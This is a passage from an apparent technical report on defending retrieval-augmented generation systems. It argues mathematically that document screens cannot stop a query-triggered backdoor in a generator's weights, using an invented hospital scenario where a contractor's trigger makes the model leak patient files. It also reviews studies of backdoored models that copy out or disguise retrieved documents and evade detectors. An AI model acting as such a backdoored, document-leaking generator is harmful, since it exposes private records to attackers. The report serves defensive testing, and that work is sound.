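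Both methods assume that the generator is honest and well informed, but a backdoored generator would be a doubtful judge, and even a sound one may know nothing about the subject. Xiang and colleagues treat the model's own knowledge as unavailable or unreliable, reasoning that otherwise nobody would need retrieval. The usual test questions don't reveal this problem because the model can often answer them from memory. Zhou and colleagues report that Mistral Nemo answered 70% correctly on Natural Questions without documents and 69% with them. But if a hospital changed its own rule on apixaban last month, the generator's memory could count against the new document.

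How well a defence works also depends heavily on the generator. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues on Natural Questions, AstuteRAG cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 92% to 9% with GPT-5.2, but only from 84% to 60% with GPT-5 mini.

### Results against planted documents

Two studies, one by Zhang, Xin and colleagues and one by Zhurekbay and colleagues, tested several defences on Natural Questions. Both used GPT-4o mini as the generator, the same retriever and five retrieved documents. For each study, the table gives the range of ASR across the attacks that aim at a particular false answer.

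| Defence | RAG Security Bench, seven attacks | *DenialRAG*, five attacks with one planted document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–97% | 49–86% |
| Perplexity filter | 50–98% | Not tested |
| TrustRAG | 3–6% | 43–75% |
| RobustRAG | 23–31% | 12–16% |
| AstuteRAG | 33–69% | 15–33% |

TrustRAG is the best of these defences in one study and the worst in the other. The number of planted documents probably explains part of the difference. The retrieval scores in RAG Security Bench imply that planted texts usually filled most of the five places, which gives TrustRAG's clustering a group to detect and leaves RobustRAG without the majority of clean documents it needs. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues also tested a single planted document on HotpotQA, and the two stages of TrustRAG together cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 68% to 13%. Zhurekbay and colleagues, with a different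 Mistral model, measured a fall from 73% to 70%. Differences in the generator or in how each team set up the defence may account for the rest. Operators should test TrustRAG on their own system before relying on it.

For attacks that try to make a system refuse to answer, the figures are even harder to interpret. Phantom never succeeded in RAG Security Bench, even with no defence, although the researchers describe their reproduction as faithful. With RobustRAG, its reported attack success rate rose to 14%, probably because a single passage read in isolation often doesn't contain the answer, and the benchmark counts the resulting refusal as a successful attack. AstuteRAG did very well against these attacks and cut the success rate of one from 87% to 1%.

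*InceptionRAG* tests five screens against attacks with two planted documents among ten, again on Natural Questions. Two of them are new here. RAGForensics uses a language model to judge the documents, and RAGDefender filters them with clustering and other lightweight machine-learning methods.

| Screen | PoisonedRAG | Direct prompt injection | InceptionRAG's split claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 55.3% | 88.0% |
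| AV Filter | 16.7% | 9.2% | 72.3% |
| FilterRAG | 3.4% | 0.3% | 40.6% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 20.1% | 31.0% | 56.5% |
| RAGForensics | 9.2% | 0.1% | 48.0% |
| RAGDefender | 1.0% | 20.1% | 28.9% |

Several screens nearly eliminated the older attacks, but all of them did worse against the attack designed with such screens in mind. The researchers had an incentive to choose conditions that suited their attack, so the range of 28.9% to 72.3% may be pessimistic for an ordinary deployment. Even so, the near-zero figures for the older attacks are not a reliable guide to how well a screen would protect against a capable adversary.

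Adding more texts with correct answers to the corpus can also weaken an attack. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues did this with the Natural Questions corpus, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate without any defence fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% when they added even more. Correct texts then made up most of the search results.

### What each screen reads and what it can change

None of the screening methods in the table would change the weights of the hospital's generator or remove a word from the user's question.

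| Defence | Reads the query? | Reads the generator's internals? | Can change anything except the documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | No | No | No |
| FilterRAG | Yes, for its keywords | No | No |
| TrustRAG, first stage | No | No | No |
| Contradiction checks such as ReliabilityRAG | Not necessarily | No | No |
| RAGPart | Yes, to search | No | No |
| RAGMask | Yes, to measure similarity | No | No |
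| Hybrid keyword and vector search | Yes, to search | No | No |
| RobustRAG | Yes, in the prompt for every group | Keyword version: no. Decoding version: next-token probabilities | Yes: it runs the generator several times and combines the results |
| Blocked attention between documents (Dekel and colleagues) | No | No, but it alters the attention pattern | Yes: which tokens the generator can draw on |
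| AV Filter | Only through the answer | Yes, attention weights | No |
| AstuteRAG; TrustRAG, second stage | Yes, to recall what the model knows | No | Yes: it adds the model's own knowledge, which can replace the documents as the basis of the answer |

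## Why screening documents cannot stop a trigger in the query

A document screen could protect the hospital in two ways. It could give the generator a selection of documents that prevents the payload, but this is useless if the payload occurs whatever the generator reads. It could also detect from the documents that a query contains a trigger, so that the operator can block the answer, but this is nearly useless if the trigger hardly changes which documents are retrieved. These two claims have separate proofs, and a backdoor can meet the conditions of one without meeting those of the other.

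Designers of document screens do not generally claim to stop such backdoors. Zhurekbay and colleagues exclude from their tests backdoors that need the attacker's words in the query. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a three-layer defence, assumes an attacker who can add documents but cannot change the model's weights.

### When the choice of documents makes no difference

Let q be a triggered query and L the set of all document lists that the screen might pass to the generator. If the screen only removes and reorders documents, L contains every selection from the retrieved documents in every order. The suppression claim's only premise is that the generator produces the payload for q whichever list in L accompanies it. The conclusion follows in three steps.

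1. Whatever the screen does, its output is some list Z in L.
2. The generator receives Z together with q, which the screen has left unchanged.
3. By the premise, the generator produces the payload.

None of these steps depends on how the screen chose Z, so the conclusion holds for a crude screen and for an ideal one that identifies every malicious document without error. It holds even for a screen that has access to both the query and the trigger, as long as it can change only the documents.

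A real backdoor may not work every time. Suppose that the payload occurs with probability at least p for every list in L. Then, under any screen,

P(payload) = Σ P(screen passes Z) · P(payload | q, Z) ≥ p,

where the sum runs over the lists in L. The sum is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least p, so it is at least p too. If p is 0.9, no choice of documents brings the attack success rate (ASR) below 90%.

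Experiments make the premise plausible for some backdoors. Peng and colleagues built their poisoned training examples from stand-in documents because they assumed the attacker knows nothing about the victim's corpus. On medical exam questions from MedQA, a backdoored Gemma model still leaked documents for 94.2% of triggered queries when the corpus held clinical guidelines, and for 98.2% when it held 100,000 Wikipedia snippets. Replacing the whole corpus changes far more than a screen would, and it did not stop the attack.

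Two averages do not show that the premise holds for every list. The tests used the top three documents, so they do not show how the model would respond to a single document. The backdoor was also less reliable in a Llama model tested on another set of medical questions, where the ASR was only 30.6%. For a backdoor like that, the claim guarantees the attacker much less.

Someone who knows the trigger, such as a researcher with a purpose-built test model, can check the premise directly if the system retrieves few documents. Three documents can form only 16 lists, counting every order and the empty list, but ten can form 9,864,101, so the researcher would have to test a sample of them.

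### What a detector can learn from the documents alone

An alarm could be useful even when no way of selecting documents helps, because the operator could respond by withholding the model's answer. We can work out how good an alarm can be if it depends only on the documents by using a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Let P₀ be the distribution of retrieved document lists for clean queries, and P₁ the distribution for the same queries with the trigger added. The total variation distance between them, as *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines it, is

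TV(P₀, P₁) = sup |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|.

Here A can be any collection of document lists, and "sup" means the largest gap over all choices of A. For example, A could be all the lists that include a report on a delayed operation. If the retriever returns such a list for 5% of clean queries and 7% of triggered ones, the distance is at least 0.02. The distance is 0 if the trigger leaves the frequency of every list unchanged, and 1 if clean and triggered queries never produce the same list.

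A detector that sees only documents has to base its decision on the list. We can therefore describe it completely by the collection A of lists on which it raises the alarm. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of triggered queries that it flags, is P₁(A). Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean queries that it flags, is P₀(A). It follows that

TPR − FPR = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁).

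This is the detection bound, which Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) state in *Blind to What They Can Fix* for any monitor that sees only part of what a system does. They point out that it also covers any reference records the monitor has. A detector that decides partly at random cannot do better, since it only mixes the results of deterministic detectors.

The bound is also as tight as a general bound can be. According to *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), the lowest possible sum of the two error rates, false alarms and misses, is exactly 1 − TV. Some detector therefore reaches this limit in theory, but building it requires knowing both distributions. An operator can estimate P₀ from ordinary traffic but cannot estimate P₁ without knowing the trigger.

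*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies the same inequality to privacy attacks, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes its use on detectors of AI-written text. Every such detector gets worse as the distance between AI and human writing shrinks.

### An example with a 3% change

Total variation distance can also be defined by pairing the outcomes of the two distributions. It is the smallest share of differing pairs that any pairing can achieve, so every pairing gives an upper limit. For a retrieval system, an easy and natural choice is to pair the documents retrieved for each clean query with those retrieved for its triggered version. The distance is then at most the share of queries whose documents change when someone adds the trigger.

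Suppose that this share is 3% and that the detector has a false positive rate of 1%. The bound says that it catches at most 1% + 3% = 4% of triggered queries. Counting shows why. Take 10,000 clean queries and their 10,000 triggered versions:

- For 9,700 of the pairs, both versions retrieve the same documents, so the detector has to treat both alike. It flags 100 clean queries in all, and so it can flag at most 100 triggered queries in these pairs.
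- For the other 300 pairs, the documents differ. At best, the detector flags all 300 triggered versions.

That makes at most 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. Such a detector would be even less useful in practice, because triggered queries are rare. If one query in 1,000 contains the trigger, then 100,000 queries include 100 triggered ones. The detector catches at most four of them and raises 999 false alarms.

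An operator could also let the detector block answers and leave the rest to a screen. The two claims then combine. The detector lets through at least 1 − FPR − TV of the triggered queries, and each of those produces the payload with probability at least p, whatever the screen does. Hence

ASR ≥ p · (1 − FPR − TV).

With p = 0.9 and the figures above, the combined defence leaves the ASR at 86.4% or higher.

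Adjusting the alarm threshold cannot get around the bound, but giving the detector more evidence can. Cao and colleagues saw this in a different setting, where they had AI agents write programs, for instance to play the arcade game Seaquest, together with checks to report when a changed environment made a program fail. The checks missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest, and no threshold made them a usable alarm. When the researchers added 32 randomly chosen statistics from the execution records to the checks, without changing the programs, the checks missed only 3.6%. In a RAG system, the additional evidence would have to come from the query, the generator's internals or the answer.

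### What one trigger did to retrieval

The 3% is invented, but the emoji test by Chen and colleagues provides measured figures. Subtracting their shares of unchanged lists from 100% gives the shares that changed, and adding 1 percentage point to each gives the limit for a detector with a 1% false positive rate.

| Collection | Queries whose top three documents changed | Most that a detector with 1% false positives can catch |
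|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Company e-mails | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| Programming questions | 13.6% | 14.6% |

These limits are several times higher than those in the invented example, but any detector that checks only the documents would still miss at least 79% of triggered queries.

The real limits are probably much lower, because a changed list can look just like the lists that clean queries retrieve. Suppose there are only two questions, asked equally often. Without the trigger, the first retrieves list X and the second list Y. With the trigger, the first retrieves Y and the second X. Each list still comes back exactly as often as before, so the distance is zero, and no detector that sees only documents can do better than chance. Something similar may happen in a large corpus when an emoji replaces one genuine medical dialogue with another that other patients' questions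 also retrieve. Nobody appears to have measured how far this lowers the distance for Chen and colleagues' trigger.

The measurement covers one kind of trigger and one retriever, and it depends on the number of documents retrieved. With fifty documents instead of three, at least one is more likely to change, so the share of changed lists would probably rise. The upper limit would then be less informative, but detection would not necessarily be easier. Operators will not know the attacker's trigger, but they can repeat the comparison on their own systems by adding harmless words or symbols to some past queries. This will show how sensitive their retriever is to such additions.

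The comparison also assumes that the attacker asks the same questions as everyone else, and the contractor at the hospital may not. If he uses the trigger mainly in questions about particular patients, his queries will retrieve patient files more often than the staff's queries do, and a detector might pick that up. But it would be detecting his unusual interest in those patients, so it would also flag a colleague with the same interest who never used the trigger.

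### Which defences the two claims cover

The detection bound applies only to defences that base their decisions on the documents alone. The suppression claim covers more defences, because it depends on what a defence can change, not on what it reads.

| Defence | Does the detection bound apply? | Does the suppression claim apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter; TrustRAG, first stage | Yes | Yes |
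| Contradiction checks such as ReliabilityRAG | Yes, if they compare only the documents | Yes |
| FilterRAG | No: it also uses the query | Yes |
| RAGMask | No: it also uses the query | Yes, if the premise also holds for documents with pieces deleted |
| RAGPart; hybrid keyword and vector search | No: they also use the query | Yes, if the premise also holds for other lists from the clean corpus |
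| AV Filter | No: it uses attention weights | Yes |
| Blocked attention between documents | It is not a detector | Not strictly: it changes how the generator processes the documents |
| RobustRAG | It is not a detector | To each separate call, but not to the combined answer |
| AstuteRAG; TrustRAG, second stage | No: they use the query and the generator's knowledge | Only if the premise also holds for text that the generator writes itself |

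The bound does not formally apply to a defence that uses the query, because the trigger is part of the defence's input. The defence may still fail to detect it. RAGMask, for example, uses the query only to calculate similarities, and Chen and colleagues' emoji hardly changed the query's vector. The similarity scores would probably change too little to cross a threshold, although nobody seems to have tested this.

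The AV Filter could plausibly detect a backdoor, since a generator copying out documents may well distribute its attention differently from one answering a question. But the filter can respond only by deleting documents. Choudhary and colleagues' algorithm removes one passage at a time until the attention variance is low enough or it reaches the operator's limit on removals. In their main experiments, with ten passages and a limit of 10%, it could remove only one. The generator then answers from the other nine, with the trigger still in the query.

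The filter may not react to the hospital's payload, because a generator that copies three documents in full may attend to all three about equally, which gives a low variance. An operator could instead use the same attention measurements to block the whole answer, but that would be monitoring the generator rather than screening documents.

Even if attention between documents is blocked, a trigger in the query can still affect the answer, because the generator can still draw on the query. The payload would probably survive, but this is a prediction about a modified generator, and the suppression claim does not prove it.

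### Five votes from the same model

RobustRAG needs a separate argument because it runs the generator several times and combines the results. Suppose that it isolates five documents, the generator answers once from each, and the majority decides. Let the payload be a fixed false answer, such as "There is no need to stop apixaban", so that the malicious votes agree with one another. If each call produces the payload with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a malicious majority is

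V(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five malicious votes. Their sum is 0.991 for p = 0.9 and 0.163 for p = 0.3. If the votes are independent, voting strengthens a backdoor when p is above 0.5 and weakens it when p is below 0.5.

RobustRAG's guarantee assumes that most of the retrieved passages are benign. In the hospital all of them are, but every call also includes the triggered query and goes to the same backdoored generator. Separating the passages protects each call from the other passages, but it does not remove the trigger from the query.

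The independence assumption is unrealistic because the five calls share the query and the weights. They differ only in the document and any sampling randomness. Suppose the backdoor reacts only to the phrasing of the question. Then all five calls produce the payload for some questions, and none do for the rest. Because the calls are fully correlated, voting doesn't change the rate at which the payload appears, whether that rate is 0.9 or 0.3.

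Partial correlation can be worse for the defender than either case. Suppose that the backdoor never works on half of the questions, and that on the other half each call produces the payload with probability 0.6. The rate for a single call is 0.3, as before. But on the susceptible half, the majority is malicious with probability V(0.6) = 0.683, so voting raises the overall rate from 0.3 to 0.341. An operator who knows only the average rate for single calls cannot tell whether voting will help.

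*TriShieldRAG* measures correlated votes, though with planted documents and uncompromised models. Its last layer gives three models from different companies the same question and retrieved documents. When the attacker's texts filled the list of documents, the models' agreement reached 0.96 and the attack succeeded about 99% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that "isolation, not vendor diversity, is what buys independence".

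Isolating documents should not help against a weight backdoor, because the votes all come from the same model and go wrong together. Using different models should help instead. If one of three generators were backdoored, the other two could outvote it, provided that they did not come from the same poisoned base model or learn from the same poisoned data. This is an inference from the argument and has not been tested. It would also require running three generators, and it changes the generator rather than improving the document screen.

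Voting might happen to help against the hospital's actual payload. Each call would copy out a different document, so the malicious answers would not match. In the keyword version of RobustRAG, the final answer draws on words that appear in several of the separate answers. The patient's name, which is in only one document, would probably not be among them. The trigger would still be in the question when the generator wrote the final answer, but the generator would have only the frequent keywords to copy. This, too, is untested. An attacker who expected voting could also choose a payload that makes the separate answers agree.

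### When the suspect model is the judge

AstuteRAG and the second stage of TrustRAG use the generator to judge retrieved documents, even though the generator is the component that may have the backdoor. If the judging prompt includes the user's question, it also includes the trigger, and the generator may produce the payload instead of a judgement. If the prompt omits the question, the generator may judge correctly, but it will approve the hospital's documents because they are genuine.

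This argument is an inference, since no published test seems to have used a backdoored generator to judge retrieved documents. The nearest result is for SelfDefend, a defence that uses a second language model to look for malicious queries. Chen and colleagues set it up with the same model as the generator. It worked well against explicit instructions to repeat the retrieved text, cutting their success rate from 58% to 11% with a Qwen model and a collection of company e-mails. It never lowered the success rate of the *RAGLeak* backdoor by more than eight percentage points.

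That does not show that the backdoor corrupted the judge. A model without the backdoor might also fail to flag a medical question that ends in an emoji. Using a separate, trusted model to judge the documents would keep the backdoored model from screening its own input, but the trusted model would approve the hospital's documents too.

### Where the argument stops

The suppression claim and the detection bound both have conditions, and several realistic attacks and defences fall outside them.

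The detection bound gives an attacker little protection if the trigger changes what the retriever returns. Retriever backdoors such as VenomRACG are designed to do this. With VenomRACG, Li and colleagues got their malicious code retrieved up to 15 times as often as with ordinary poisoning. Let A be the set of retrieved lists that contain a planted snippet. Planted snippets reached the top five for about half of the targeted requests, so if such lists rarely come back otherwise, the distance is around 0.5, and the bound allows a detector to catch about half of the attacks with few false alarms. Whether anyone can build such a detector depends on how well the planted code blends in. The suppression claim does not apply either, because removing the planted code removes the pattern that the generator would have copied.

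A document screen that looks for a retrieval backdoor's trigger will find nothing, because the trigger is outside the poisoned document. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that these backdoors defeat "any per-document screen by construction", but that goes too far, since a screen can still examine the planted text.

A weight backdoor may also need more than the trigger. Suppose the hospital's model leaks only if the query ends in "Cordially" and one of the documents names a patient. The payload then does not occur for document lists without patient files, so the premise of the suppression claim is false. A screen that happened to drop patient files would prevent the leak. The detection bound still holds because the same documents come back with and without the trigger. The screen would therefore prevent the leak without giving any sign of an attack.

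Neither claim covers a generator that reacts to a trigger in the retrieved documents, a case that Tran and colleagues include in their definition of training-time backdoors. In that case, the screen could stop the attack by removing or rewriting the document that contains the trigger.

The argument assumes that the query reaches the generator unchanged, so it does not cover defences that may detect the trigger by reading the query or remove it by changing the query. Rewriting the question, a defence that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, could disable a trigger only if the new wording replaces the original and no longer contains the trigger. The suppression claim also does not cover adding other text to the prompt, such as clean examples, which may change the generator's response.

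The detection bound applies to a single query, but a detector that follows a user over many queries can add up small differences. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, where δ is the total variation distance. Ignoring a constant factor, that is roughly a thousand triggered queries for δ = 0.03 and about 25 for δ = 0.2. If δ is zero, no number of queries is enough. The result assumes that the detector knows both distributions, so an operator who does not know the trigger would need more queries. A contractor who wants one patient's file may need only one.

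A screen that passes no documents at all would stop the payload that copies out documents, because the generator would have nothing from the corpus to copy. But the screen cannot tell which queries contain the trigger, so it would have to withhold documents from every query. The hospital would be left with a model that answers from memory, which is not the service it wanted. A false answer or a refusal needs no material from the corpus, so even withholding every document might not stop those payloads.

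Between these extremes, the screen affects how much leaks. If it dropped the report on the delayed operation, the contractor would get a guideline and a checklist but no patient's name. But the report is genuine and relevant to the question, so a screen that looks for malicious text should let it through. A rule about who may read which files would block it, because the contractor has no right to open it.

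## Experiments with backdoored generators and how to test your own pipeline

Two published studies put a backdoored generator into a RAG system with a clean retriever and corpus, as at the hospital. In both, the backdoor makes the generator leak the retrieved documents. Peng and colleagues say they were the first to extract documents from a RAG system through a backdoor. Chen and colleagues later built a version of the attack that is harder to spot. Neither team tested a document screen, so an operator who wants a figure for how well a screen performs has to measure it.

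### Leaks in plain text

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned three models on medical questions, with poisoned examples making up 5% of the data. They asked each system 500 test questions from each of four collections, with the trigger attached. They counted a verbatim leak as a success if more than 95% of a retrieved document's entities, such as names and technical terms, reappeared in the answer.

| Generator | MedQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Average |
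|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 30.6% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 94.2% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 89.8% | 94.1% |

Without the PubMedQA result, Llama's average would be 98.6%. The same procedure worked about 90% of the time or more in eleven of the twelve combinations, but less than a third of the time in the other, so one failed attempt to reproduce such an attack is weak evidence that the attack is harmless. The MMLU collection has no training portion, so the researchers tested it on the models they had fine-tuned on MedMCQA, and the backdoor still worked on the unfamiliar questions.

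To check whether the models were simply following instructions, Peng and colleagues also used three prompts that lacked the trigger but asked the model to repeat its context. These succeeded on the original Llama model in 9.2% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the prompt and the questions. On Gemma they never succeeded in more than 1% of cases, so Gemma's 94.1% must come from the backdoor.

An operator who fine-tunes in-house is also vulnerable if the training data are poisoned. In a further experiment, the system's owner trained the model on a poisoned public dataset together with the organisation's own documents, and the average attack success rate was 90.85%.

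The researchers trained a second backdoor to paraphrase the documents instead of copying them. To count as a success, an answer had to preserve at least 61% of the entities, a threshold they chose after GPT-4 judged 100 examples. This backdoor succeeded in 63.6% of cases on average with Gemma. They then tried two defences on Gemma with the MedMCQA questions.

| Defence | ASR, verbatim leak | ASR, paraphrased leak |
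|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 65.4% |
| An instruction not to repeat anything from the context | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| A filter on the output | 0.0% | 43.0% |

The instruction prevented about a dozen leaks in 500 questions. The filter stopped every verbatim leak, but only because it blocked any answer whose entity overlap with the documents exceeded 95%, the same threshold that defined a successful verbatim leak. An answer that reproduced 94% of the entities would pass the filter and still count as a failed verbatim attack. At the hospital, such an answer could easily include the patient's name. Paraphrased leaks counted from 61% overlap upwards, and 43.0% of the answers evidently fell between the two thresholds.

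The backdoor also made Gemma easier to attack without the trigger. On MedMCQA, the three prompts that ask for the context succeeded in 1.0%, 0.2% and 0.4% of cases with the original model, and in 19.4%, 16.0% and 18.0% with the backdoored model. A Gemma fine-tuned on clean data stayed at or below 0.6%, so ordinary fine-tuning does not explain the change. Peng and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples strengthened a general tendency to repeat text from the context.

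An operator might treat this tendency as a warning sign, but it would be a weak one, because in some tests a clean Llama model also obeyed these prompts most of the time. The operator would need to compare the suspect model with a clean version of the same model, fine-tuned for the same job.

### Leaks in disguise

An output filter of this kind depends on the leaked text resembling the original. Chen and colleagues trained generators to disguise the retrieved text in a way the attacker could undo. They tested models of about three billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families on 2,000 questions from each of three collections. The attack success rate was 91 to 100% on medical questions, 58 to 73% on company e-mails and 86 to 88% on programming questions. Because the clean models already met the success criterion on 40 to 44% of the programming questions, the backdoor added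 only 43 to 46 percentage points there. Other models, from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave broadly similar results.

The leaked text can have little to do with the question. In one of their examples, a user asks for the dates of a golf championship. The model gives the dates when the trigger is absent, but when it is present, the model writes out the whole retrieved e-mail in disguised form. The attacker recovers most of it, including e-mail addresses and telephone numbers.

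The attack requires an attacker with more control over the fine-tuning data than the one in the earlier study. Poisoned examples made up 40% of the data, eight times the share that Peng and colleagues used. The success rate rose steeply until the share reached 20 to 40%, so an outsider who contributes a few per cent of somebody else's data could not expect these results. The hospital is still exposed because it depends on a supplier who trains the entire model and could poison that much of the data.

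Chen and colleagues also ran the older verbatim backdoor on their own models and data, where it succeeded in 63 to 100% of cases. This amounts to an independent repetition of the first study's main finding. They then compared how both attacks fared against three detectors:

- Similarity detection blocks an answer if its text overlap with the retrieved documents exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
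- SelfDefend, as before, has a second model check the query.
- CanaryRAG, which *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) introduced, hides random strings in the retrieved documents and runs each query along two paths. On the first, the strings should never appear in the answer. On the second, a modified query asks for the string, and its absence suggests that somebody has told the model to suppress it.

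| Detector | Verbatim leak, nine combinations of model and collection | Disguised leak, the same nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity detection | ASR fell to 0% in all of them | ASR fell by at most 1 point |
| SelfDefend | ASR fell by at most 18 points | ASR fell by at most 8 points |
| CanaryRAG | ASR fell to between 0% and 12% | ASR fell by at most 10 points |

The zeros for similarity detection again follow from the definitions, because the detector's threshold, an overlap above 0.5, was also the criterion for a successful leak. If 40 to 44% of a clean model's answers to programming questions exceed that threshold, the detector would block about that share of legitimate programming answers.

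An emoji contains little for SelfDefend to detect, but CanaryRAG's failure is harder to explain. A generator that disguises everything it writes should fail the check on the second path, where the string has to appear in plain text. The modified query may not have activated the backdoor, but it is impossible to tell from the reported figures.

Another check worked much better. A language model reads the user's question and the answer, and judges whether the answer fits what the user wanted. With GPT-5.5 as the auditor, the check flagged every triggered output. With a separate copy of the target generator, it flagged 94 to 100%. The check added an average of about a second per query. However, Chen and colleagues give no false positive rate, so we can't tell how many ordinary answers the auditor would block. A fluent false answer would also be harder to detect, because a payload such as "There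 is no need to stop apixaban" is the kind of answer the nurse's question calls for.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models again, on clean data only. The ASR on medical questions fell by at most two points and remained between 89% and 100%. On e-mails and code it was between 54% and 86%. These ranges don't show that retraining partly worked for the Qwen model on programming questions. There, the average overlap between the recovered and the original code fell from 0.87 to 0.60, compared with 0.46 for the clean model's ordinary answers. Retraining also lowered the Llama model's score for code quality from 0.92 to 0.81. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that further training left a different data-stealing backdoor intact.

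### What these studies leave unmeasured

The two teams tested instructions, checks on the query or the answer, and retraining, but not a perplexity filter, TrustRAG, RobustRAG or any other document screen. Their results therefore do not show what happens when a particular screen changes the documents.

Searches of the main preprint archive for computer science, up to October 2026, found no study that tests document screens on a generator with a backdoor in its weights, though one may exist elsewhere. Research on screens has focused on planted documents. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tabulates 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning by how the researchers constructed the planted text. Its own threat model lets the attacker control the content of some documents and nothing else.

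Tests of these defences also tend to leave out the hospital's payload. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) surveys what RAG defence studies measure and groups defences against poisoning under protecting the integrity of answers. No study in that category measured whether an attacker could still recover protected text with the defence in place.

The gap is understandable, because a researcher who expects a screen to make no difference has little reason to spend weeks confirming it. But an operator may need a measurement to justify the hospital's security to an auditor, and the argument about suppression relies on a premise that may not hold for some backdoors.

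### A test with a planted backdoor

An operator cannot test what an unknown trigger does, but can test the pipeline with a known backdoor. The security team fine-tunes an isolated copy of the generator so that a chosen trigger makes it write a harmless marker, such as "TEST-4417-HERON", in its answer. A program can count the marker by exact matching, and a clean model will almost never write it by chance. The test corpus should contain only public or invented documents, and the team should delete the backdoored copy afterwards.

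The test has four switches:

- Trigger: present in the query or absent.
- Generator: backdoored or clean. The clean one should have the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples, since otherwise the fine-tuning itself could cause a difference.
- Documents: present in the prompt or absent.
- Screen: on or off.

That makes sixteen combinations, but screening has no effect when there are no documents, which leaves twelve. The team should run every question through all twelve with the same wording and generator settings. If the generator's output varies at random, the team should turn the randomness off or repeat each run several times. It should also log which documents the retriever returned and which the screen removed.

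Removing the documents helps to locate the rule. Dahal and Xiong (2026) did something similar with planted documents in *Prevented is Not Protected*. In one setting, with five planted passages available for each question, the generator switched to the attacker's answer on 90 of 100 questions. After they removed the planted passages and reran the generator, it stopped giving that answer on 87 of the 90. A weight backdoor's marker should usually survive this removal. If it disappears, the payload depends on something in the documents.

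A screen that makes no difference to the backdoor may not be working at all. It may be connected to the wrong index, or set to record suspicious documents without removing them. The test therefore needs a positive control, a case in which the screen should work. The team plants documents that lead the clean generator to write the marker, then runs the questions with the screen on and off.

The number of planted documents has to suit the screen being tested. On HotpotQA, with five planted passages per question, Dahal and Xiong found that TrustRAG cut the number of answers containing the attacker's claim from 96 to 32 in 100. With one planted passage, the number stayed at 60, so a team that used one passage as its control might have concluded that TrustRAG was not running. By contrast, an alarm based on the gap between retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage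 but none of 96 with five, because every document in the list then came from the attacker and there was no gap to detect.

Two measures from *GuardRAG* (2026) are useful for the control: the share of retrieved poisoned documents that the screen removes, and the share of harmless documents that it removes. The team can calculate both from the logs before anyone reads an answer.

A fixed marker is the simplest payload to test, but also the least likely to depend on the documents. The hospital's payload copies the retrieved text, so to imitate it, the team can plant a second backdoor that does the same and put a different random string into each invented patient file. The team can then count the strings in the answers to see how many files leaked and whether the screen reduced that number.

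The strength of the backdoor also affects what a test can show. If the marker appears in 95% of triggered runs, a defence that combines several answers can hardly make things worse, and the test will not show whether the defence helps at lower rates. A team that uses RobustRAG should also try a backdoor that works perhaps 30% of the time, as the one in Llama did on PubMedQA.

### A worked example with invented numbers

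Suppose the hospital runs the test with 300 questions. This table gives invented figures for the number of answers that contain the marker.

| Generator and corpus | Trigger | No documents | Documents, screen off | Documents, screen on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, clean corpus | Yes | 279 | 285 | 282 |
| Backdoored, clean corpus | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, clean corpus | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
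| Clean, clean corpus | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive control: clean generator, planted documents | No | Not applicable | 246 | 15 |

The marker appears only when the backdoored generator receives the trigger, and it appears almost as often without documents as with them. The screen reduced the marker count from 285 to 282, or from 95% to 94%. In the positive control, it reduced the count from 246 to 15. So the screen could stop planted documents, but it had almost no effect on the backdoor.

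Each question ran both with and without the screen, so we can test whether the fall from 285 to 282 is a real effect by looking at the answers that changed. Suppose that five answers lost the marker when the screen was on and two gained it. If the screen had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 45% of the time. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The data are compatible with no effect and, at that level of confidence, rule out a reduction large enough to matter.

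Other results would lead to different conclusions. If the count fell to 60 with the screen on and to nearly zero without documents, the payload would depend on the documents, and the team should find out which ones the screen had removed. If the clean generator also wrote the marker in response to the trigger, the rule would have to be somewhere else, such as the chat template. If the positive control stayed near 246 with the screen on, the test could not show anything about backdoors until the team repaired the screen or chose a better control.

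The zeros need care too. If the true rate of the payload is p and the questions are independent, the probability of seeing none in 300 is

P(0 in 300) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 1%, this equals 0.049, so a system that produces the payload once in every hundred queries would pass a test of 300 questions about one time in twenty. When none of the n questions in a test produces the payload, the 95% upper limit for the true rate is about 3/n. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 questions.

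This matters most for a defence that appears to stop a backdoor completely. An attacker who knows the trigger can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a leak, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of causing at least one.

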